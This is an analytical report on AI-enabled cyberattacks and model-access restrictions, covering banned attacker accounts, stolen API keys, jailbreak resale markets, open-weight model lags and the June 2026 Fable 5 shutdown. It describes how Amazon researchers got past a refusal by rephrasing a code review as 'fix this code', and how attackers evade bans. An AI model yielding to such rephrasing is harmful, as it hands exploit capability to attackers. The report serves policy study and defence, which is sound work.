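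In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and these scored highest on the paper's measure of risk. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

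In March 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. None completed the whole attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. Models have improved since. In tests that British and American government institutes published in July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten.

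The NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at about £65. Almost any criminal can afford that, so the main obstacles to using a frontier model are getting an account and getting past the safeguards.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Many attackers go to considerable trouble to use closed models, though Saxe expects them to make little use of these models, where they would be watched. Some steal API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

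Stolen keys are weaker evidence of demand for closed models than they first appear. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a key, use it for free computing, or hide behind its owner's name. An attacker might steal a key for any of these reasons even if an open-weight model were just as good.

The case of GTG-50020 is clearer evidence that some criminals prefer closed models to ones they can download for free. This criminal's stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, including attacks on companies that test or resell AI, and all of them failed. An attacker satisfied with a free model would probably not have made that effort.

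That failure matters because stolen accounts could undermine vetted access. The hacking cases Anthropic found all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have deterred or stopped attackers. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

Simpler barriers often fail. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for Iranian propaganda institutions opened accounts using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try a script that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so several people can share them. Some of this software is freely available and has legitimate uses.

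### What criminals are buying

Criminals also buy AI from one another. A "criminal chatbot" might be a model that criminals trained themselves, an open-weight model without its safety training, or a commercial model under another name, and the buyer may not know which. If the seller passes requests to a commercial model, the model's developer can cut off every customer at once by finding and closing the seller's accounts. No developer can do that if the seller runs an open-weight model.

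The evidence suggests that criminals and state hackers often use models from legitimate developers. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's findings from February 2026, mentions underground "jailbreak" services, which sell ways around a model's safeguards. These services depend on models that someone else has trained to refuse some requests. In May, Google noted that it had previously found AI tools for sale on underground markets, but that state hackers and criminals were still using commercially available models. It described a trade in accounts and relays, but did not describe any capable model that criminals had trained from scratch.

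Some of the AI access on sale is fake. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, stole the customers' Claude login details and sold them to other resellers. Even attackers may therefore be wrong about which model they used.

This market weakens the argument some security companies made in 2023 that a pause would leave criminals free to develop their own AI. A criminal who resells Claude gets a better product only when Anthropic releases one, so a pause at Anthropic would hold him back too. A seller of open-weight models also depends on the developers who publish them, although those developers might not join the pause.

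### What developers cannot see

None of these cases shows what share of AI-assisted attacks depends on closed models, because a developer can detect misuse only on its own service, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer.

Suppose that 1,000 attackers use closed models and the developers catch 800 of them. Their reports will cover the same 800 whether another 100 or another 10,000 attackers use open-weight models. The share of attackers using closed models would be about 91% (1,000 / 1,100) in the first case and about 9% (1,000 / 11,000) in the second.

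The published cases are not a random sample of the misuse on a developer's own service either. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts they had enough detail about. Careless attackers are also easier to catch. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his server, and the Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Attackers who hid their purpose better may be missing from the reports.

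Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, had to rely on much the same material. They found growing evidence from AI companies' security analyses that attackers use AI. They wrote that systematic data remained limited on how common and severe the harm from AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail is.

Investigators who start with the victims can find attacks that a developer would miss, but they may not be able to identify the model. Google was highly confident that AI had helped write the criminals' zero-day exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Either another company's closed model or an open-weight model could have produced it. Amazon investigated a campaign in which an attacker used several generative AI services and breached more than 600 firewalls, according to the security news site Fixed Intel.

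In its *Digital Defense Report*, which covers the year to June, Microsoft (2026) says AI has shortened the security cycle from days to minutes. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported that the company also warned that attackers had gained the advantage through speed and scale. If Microsoft is right, the stakes are high, but a faster attack is not evidence of which model the attacker used.

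Saxe could therefore be right about most attackers, but he is wrong about some of the most capable ones. GTG-20006 used AI throughout its operations, and Anthropic's evidence on it fits public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Saxe also assumes that attackers expect the developer to stop them in time, but an attacker who works fast enough can accept being banned the following week. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

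### What happens after a ban

Some attackers return to an AI model after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and, expecting the person to open new ones, built detectors for the operation's habits.

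Other attackers can switch quickly because they already use more than one model. The returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different models for different parts of its work. A ban by one developer may only inconvenience a group that pools accounts from three.

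Some attackers presumably give up, but developers have no good way of counting them, because an attacker who quits looks the same to a developer as one who has moved to an open-weight model. Anthropic did not say in its account of GTG-1002 whether the group carried on elsewhere after the bans and new safeguards.

Banning an attacker's accounts may help even if the attacker returns. Anthropic had to investigate GTG-1002's campaign to find its accounts, which allowed it to warn organisations under attack. When an attacker uses an open-weight model, the victims get no warning from the model's developer. This is a good reason to prefer that attackers use closed models, and it supports Saxe's proposal to make such models widely available with monitoring. But a warning is much less useful after the data has been stolen.

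Persistent enforcement might also matter. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) argues that criminals adapt when investigators shut down one of the services they buy, while sustained pressure breaks up the market. The claim is about criminal services in general, and AI accounts may be easier to replace. Developers would probably have to act together, since an attacker banned by one could otherwise switch to another.

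Refusals take effect sooner than bans, though attackers often adjust to them. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, hoping to provoke the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have made the propaganda less dangerous, though it didn't stop it.

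Many requests from attackers give a developer no obvious reason to refuse. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that attackers jailbreak models and also exploit the models' ordinary abilities. A request to translate an email or correct a script may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or an office worker.

### Who depends on closed models most

Attackers with more ambition than skill would probably lose the most from AI restrictions. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of records. Before AI models, one person could hardly have done this without unusual skill and a lot of time. If a restriction left only much weaker models, attackers like this one might have to settle for simpler crimes.

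Many low-skill criminals want AI only for simple tasks. OpenAI found that a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, was using AI to do its existing work faster and more accurately. Such a group would lose little without access to the newest model.

An attacker's skill alone doesn't reliably predict how much help they get from a model. Guru and colleagues compared attackers' technical sophistication with the rest of their risk score, which includes how much the model contributed, and found a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The attackers who scored highest tended to use Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network. That work is much harder to do with a weak model than phishing is.

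Organised criminals have more ways to replace a model. They can buy accounts, steal API keys or pay someone to run an open-weight model for them. Many of their tasks also don't need the most capable models. The ransomware group Qilin, for example, uses language models to write destructive scripts, according to Bianco (2026) in *Should you care about an “AI slowdown”?*, a newsletter from the security company Cisco Talos. Bianco doubts that slower AI development would affect security much, because practically every recent model can already find an uncomfortable number of flaws in old software. That is a reasonable argument about a development pause, but it doesn't apply to a ban or access restriction that takes one of those models away.

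States depend least on any particular model, since they can employ skilled hackers and run open-weight models on their own computers. Closed models still save them labour. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits, which would have been impractical without AI. If it lost access, the group could use an open-weight model for the same work. The setback would depend on how much worse that model is at finding and exploiting flaws.

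## How soon can people shut out of the best models find a substitute?

People shut out of the best models can usually find a substitute within three to seven months. The obvious substitute for a closed frontier model is the best open-weight one, which in late 2026 was about three months behind on general tests and six or seven months behind on computer security. Researchers reached these figures in different ways, and each figure averages over many tasks, so a particular attacker or defender may wait much longer or may not have to wait at all.

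### How researchers measure the lag

The estimates share a basic method. A researcher gives open-weight and closed models the same tests and finds the first closed model that did as well as the best open-weight one. The estimate is the time from that closed model's release to either the open-weight model's release or the day the researcher is writing, and the choice of end date can change the answer by months.

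Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the lag both ways, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that compares models over time. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Nobody published a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

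Someone shut out of Fable 5.1 would have waited 64 days for an equally good substitute, which is the lag that matters in the worked example above. The 93-day figure measures how far behind the frontier that person was in December. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so the laboratories may have been further ahead in private.

The wait also depends on which substitutes the rules allow. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. A company barred from using Chinese models is therefore about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

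Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), measured the lag in computer security with an index built by their employer, the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, the index combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that put it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. Those releases were seven and six months before October, so the lag is of Raschka's second kind. The wait for a substitute was somewhat shorter, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 before Lee and Barry made their count. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

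In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how long after a frontier model's release an open-weight model of similar ability comes out. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

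The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between the general and security figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate the lag on unfamiliar work.

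A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. In February 2026, the length of security tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. Progress has been uneven, however. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April, was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, and AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By October, GLM-5.3 was within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's security index, but the best closed models had reached 171.

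### The government test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the 27 July date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed public comparison of an open-weight model with the best closed models on attack tasks.

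The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, but the strongest closed models were well ahead on both tests:

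| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits of the most severe kind, which let an attacker take over the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The institutes ran the American closed models with their safeguards off to measure the most these models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares Kimi K3 with a closed model as a trusted tester might get it, or as an attacker would if he could remove every safeguard. The public gets the closed models with safeguards on, so someone with an ordinary account can do less with them than the table shows. If a closed model refuses a task, a weaker model that attempts it may be more useful, as Hugging Face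 found when it turned to GLM-5.2 that same month.

The results probably overstate what any of these models could do to a well-defended company. The simulated network had no staff or software to fight off attacks, the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a route through the network. The comparison is also rough, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few of their tests. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, got similar results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, though it recorded no verified successes on a harder set of problems.

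Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights were released, so it was weaker at attacks than its overall ability would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) as a possible reason.

### Had Chinese models already caught up in June?

A month before that test, Axios reported that two security evaluations, which it did not name, showed Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. The idea spread quickly. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was too late to keep such capabilities from attackers.

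Other reports from the same days made a narrower claim. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but still trailed American models in other areas. It also cites the security company Semgrep's tests, which may have been one of the two evaluations Axios meant.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test of how well AI tools find one type of vulnerability, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. The score combines the share of a tool's reports that are correct with the share of real flaws that it finds. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Anthropic's Claude Code scored between 28% and 37%, depending on the version of Opus behind it, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Despite the title, Semgrep did not test Mythos, and it warned that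 this was "one task, one dataset, one run".

Semgrep looked more closely in July and found that the models were level partly because none of them was very good. *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes a test in which each model scanned the most difficult code in the collection five times. That code contained 27 known flaws of this type, and all the models missed the same 19. GLM-5.2 found 22% of the flaws over its five scans and Opus 4.8 found 15%, but Opus found almost the same ones every time, while GLM-5.2 found some in only one or two scans.

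The June and July results are compatible because they measure different abilities. An open-weight model could match some leading closed models at spotting certain flaws and still be far behind at turning a flaw into an exploit or completing a long attack. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in computer security than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 later showed the same pattern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. Yet it was half a year behind on Epoch AI's index, which mostly tests exploits.

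This matters for the claim that restrictions disarm defenders, because the substitutes are best at finding software flaws and weakest at exploiting them. A software maintainer mainly needs to find and fix flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them. If the pattern holds, losing the best closed models would set back an ambitious attacker more than a maintainer who can use open-weight ones. However, security teams also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker who targets old, unpatched software may not need a difficult exploit.

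### The model and the system around it

All these tests compare models, but people use a model inside software that chooses what the model reads, gives it tools and checks its answers. Riegler and colleagues (2026) argue that capability lies in this whole system, not the model alone. In their experiment, a small model inside a pipeline built by experts found all nine planted flaws. Without the pipeline, it found none under the strict test.

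Semgrep's June figures show a similar effect with a frontier model. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in OpenAI's own coding tool and 61% in Semgrep's system, which first lists the places in a program where the flaw could occur and then directs the model to them. This gap is much bigger than the one between GLM-5.2 and Claude Code. Semgrep sells the system, so it has a reason to stress the result. Another security company, Aisle, said in June that its system was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

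Opponents of restrictions can cite Riegler's experiment as evidence that withholding frontier models is futile. If a small model that anyone can download finds every flaw when used in the right pipeline, then a gang with a good engineer does not need Mythos.

Supporters of restrictions can cite the same experiment, because the small model found nothing on its own. An attacker who lacks the expertise to build the pipeline gets little from downloading the model, and would lose a lot without access to a frontier model that could do more of the work unaided. Defenders know their own code, and the experiment suggests that those with the staff, or the money to bring in expertise, can make up for losing a frontier model by building a pipeline themselves.

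The two readings differ over who will have good pipelines. Few people have the expertise to build one, but a pipeline is software, so one expert can publish it for thousands of people to use. Some attackers already use automated attack software that anyone can download. As such tools improve, the supporters' reading will hold less well for attackers, but small hospitals will also find it easier to do without a frontier model. Nine planted flaws are too few to show how well a small model would do on large, messy programs, where nobody knows in advance what flaws there are.

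### What a delay of some months is worth

A delay most helps defenders who have the closed model while others wait. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for these defenders before attackers can get the same capability without safeguards. With the adoption times in the worked example, a lag of four to seven months would put vetted defenders two to five months ahead of attackers, provided the restriction lasted that long. A company that maintains a browser or an operating system could fix many flaws in that time.

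People who are slow to install fixes would benefit much less, because the substitutes are already good enough for attackers to use against them. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was then half a year behind the frontier, so keeping the newest closed models away from attackers would not have prevented these exploits.

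How much the delay hurts defenders left off the list depends on their work. A small firm checking its own code for common flaws can use an open-weight model and may lose almost nothing. A researcher who studies what attackers will be able to do next year loses more, because the substitute can do only what the best models could do some months ago. One such researcher told Axios in June that restrictions on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what was coming.

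Low-skill attackers, who depend most on closed models, may also wait longest for a substitute. The best open-weight models are cheap to use but hard to host. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. An attacker who wants to run the model at home, where no hosting company can see it, has to use a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. The delay for a lone hacktivist might therefore be closer to twelve months than to four, while an organised gang can rent the hardware as soon as the weights are released.

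Intelligence services may not have to wait at all. The figures above cover only publicly available models, and a state may have better ones. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China privately had very good models. But in May, Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Neither could point to public evidence about secret models, and whether a restriction would hold back a major state depends on which of them is right.

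If open-weight developers kept up their 2026 pace during a development pause, they would match the paused models on general tests after about three months and on security after four to seven months. They might take longer if they rely on distilling new closed models, since there would be no new ones to distill.

GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and it refused none of the dual-use tasks among them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If defences in biology take years, as Amodei warned, a delay of a few months would mainly postpone the danger.

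## What happened when the US government cut off two leading models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. More than a hundred security specialists protested that the order had disarmed defenders. The only careful measurement so far found that programmers' output barely fell, because most of the users it followed moved to a slightly weaker model. Nobody appears to have measured how the shutdown affected security work or attacks.

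### From release to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and vetted defenders in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Researchers at Amazon found a way to jailbreak Fable and promptly told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call scheduled for another purpose.

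The next day, according to an Anthropic source who spoke to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

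Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order under a 2018 export control law. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that export control experts doubted whether the law allowed the order, because customers use a closed model remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, was among the users that had lost access. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

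| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, with an extra filter | The same organisations, with other partners to follow |

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick attached three conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

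Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### Why the government acted

Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, getting it to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and disputes only how much this mattered. Officials had some reason to take the jailbreak seriously. Anthropic had repeatedly described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, and two days after it released one with safeguards, officials had a report of a way around them. According to David Sacks, the White House adviser, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source close to Anthropic told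 Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Reuters saw a copy, so there is little doubt that he raised this possibility.

The claim that a China-linked group had already used Mythos is much less certain. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported it, citing one unnamed person, and gave no detail about which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. Two days later the White House told Axios that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

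Tom's Hardware, drawing on reporting by Wired, identified the organisation as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, which had joined Project Glasswing in early June. The company earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The worry was about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese interests, and about a joint venture that had run for more than twenty years with the state-owned carrier China Unicom (described in heise online's *Anthropic*). Anthropic had already revoked SK Telecom's access when the White House asked, so the order was not needed to cut the company off. The episode may, however, explain why officials distrusted Anthropic by 12 June. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone in China used the model.

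In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes two standards a government might apply in such a case. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, however common that capability is. The narrower standard spares companies pointless restrictions, while the broader one is easier to administer and lets a government act before a capability has spread irreversibly.

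Irreversibility is a weaker reason to restrict Fable than to restrict an open-weight model, because Anthropic withdrew Fable from every customer within hours. Attackers would still keep what they had already learned from it, and a rival could have copied some of its abilities by distillation. These risks might justify a fast response to a serious jailbreak. How serious this one was depended on how much it added to what other models could do, and Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the two sides had no shared way to measure that.

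### The security specialists' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos published an open letter at freefable.org asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The reported number of signatures varies with when they were counted. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* gives over 40 on Sunday evening, Freifeld and Shepardson give more than 80 for the same day, and SC Media counted 126 later that week. At least 26 of the 126 signatories were current or former heads of security at companies.

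Much of the letter rests on the signatories' claim that the jailbreak Amazon had found only made Fable review code for flaws, which they did not regard as an offensive capability. Most of them had not seen Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a signatory to whom Anthropic had privately given the report, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she published on 15 June. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it.

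According to Moussouris, the researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defence.

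Anthropic gives the same account but adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. A script may have to attempt the attack to prove that a repair works, so Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same output. Stamos told Axios that such a "proof of concept" can give attackers a blueprint but also helps security teams protect their systems. The requests were therefore for ordinary code repair, but some of the output could be used for both attack and defense.

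The signatories also said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published nothing to contradict it. On 18 June, a congressional letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether it had tested all the models to the same standard. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Commerce had not restricted Daybreak, a comparable OpenAI security product.

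The letter is less convincing when it plays down how far the Mythos models stand out from others. The signatories accepted that these models find flaws and build exploits well, but called them "not uniquely good" at it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that CAISI uses, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the government's order, nevertheless criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

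The signatories wanted rules based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced openly, with restrictions no wider than public safety required. They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that China's government probably had better ones in private. The measurements in the previous section support the claim about open-weight models, but the claim about private ones is a guess.

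Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique almost every time, so she was wrong about the first point. But Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, expected the filter to make defensive work with Fable even harder. The filter could therefore hinder defenders for longer than the shutdown did.

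### How much did defenders lose?

The letter's signatories said that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but also that other models could do the same work. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, objected that these claims contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The claims can both be true if the first is about Mythos and the second is about Fable, because only Fable was easy to replace for security work.

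Fable's safeguards had already made it a poor security tool. The signatories themselves said its refusals had become a joke among security professionals on launch day. When Fable's filters blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in one in five Fable runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computing tasks. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the shutdown, so a security team that lost Fable on 12 June may have kept getting many of its answers from the same model. The team had also had only three days to come to depend on Fable.

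*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the shutdown as a natural experiment on programming. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. It recorded how many of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, were accepted, or "merged", within seven days. The second group serves as a comparison because anything that affected all developers in June, such as a holiday, should show up in both groups.

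| Measure, for the developers who had used Fable 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests naming Fable 5, before the shutdown | 82.3% |
| Pull requests naming Fable 5, during it | 0.9% |
| Pull requests naming Opus 4.8, during it | 74.6% |
| Pull requests naming Fable 5, in the two weeks after it returned | 26.9% |
| Effect of having Fable 5 on the share merged within seven days | +1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3) |

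The interval includes zero, so Hua could not tell whether Fable helped at all, though a gain of much more than four points is unlikely. The developers did not slow down either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards. Yet Fable had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known coding benchmark, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Hua suggests that the older model could already do the work developers usually give to AI.

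This is limited evidence. The developers' projects were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample that Hua examined, the developers had approved 95% of the merges themselves, so a merge shows that the author was satisfied but doesn't establish that the code was safe. A model could catch more security flaws without changing the merge rate.

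Demand for Fable after its return also suggests that most customers thought they could manage without it. About a month after launch, it accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic usage in the billing data that Tunguz cites, partly because of its price.

The users of Mythos 5, by contrast, were defenders chosen to look for vulnerabilities. Mosk studied 13 large American companies and organisations in Project Glasswing, most of which had used the earlier Mythos Preview since March or April. Their disclosures rose by about 36 vulnerabilities each per month, relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not get the model.

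If each of the 13 had lost that whole gain during the two-week interruption from 12 to 26 June, each would have disclosed about 36 × 14 / 30 ≈ 17 fewer vulnerabilities, or roughly 220 in total. The true loss was probably smaller, because they could have found many of the same flaws two weeks later and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. If that included Mythos Preview, the partners lost only the improvement from one version to the next.

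Disclosures by these organisations rose in June to more than four times their 2025 average. But this doesn't prove that the shutdown was harmless, since organisations often disclose a flaw weeks or months after finding it. A month into the programme, Glasswing partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws and had not yet disclosed most of them. June's figures may largely reflect work done in April and May.

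### What attackers lost

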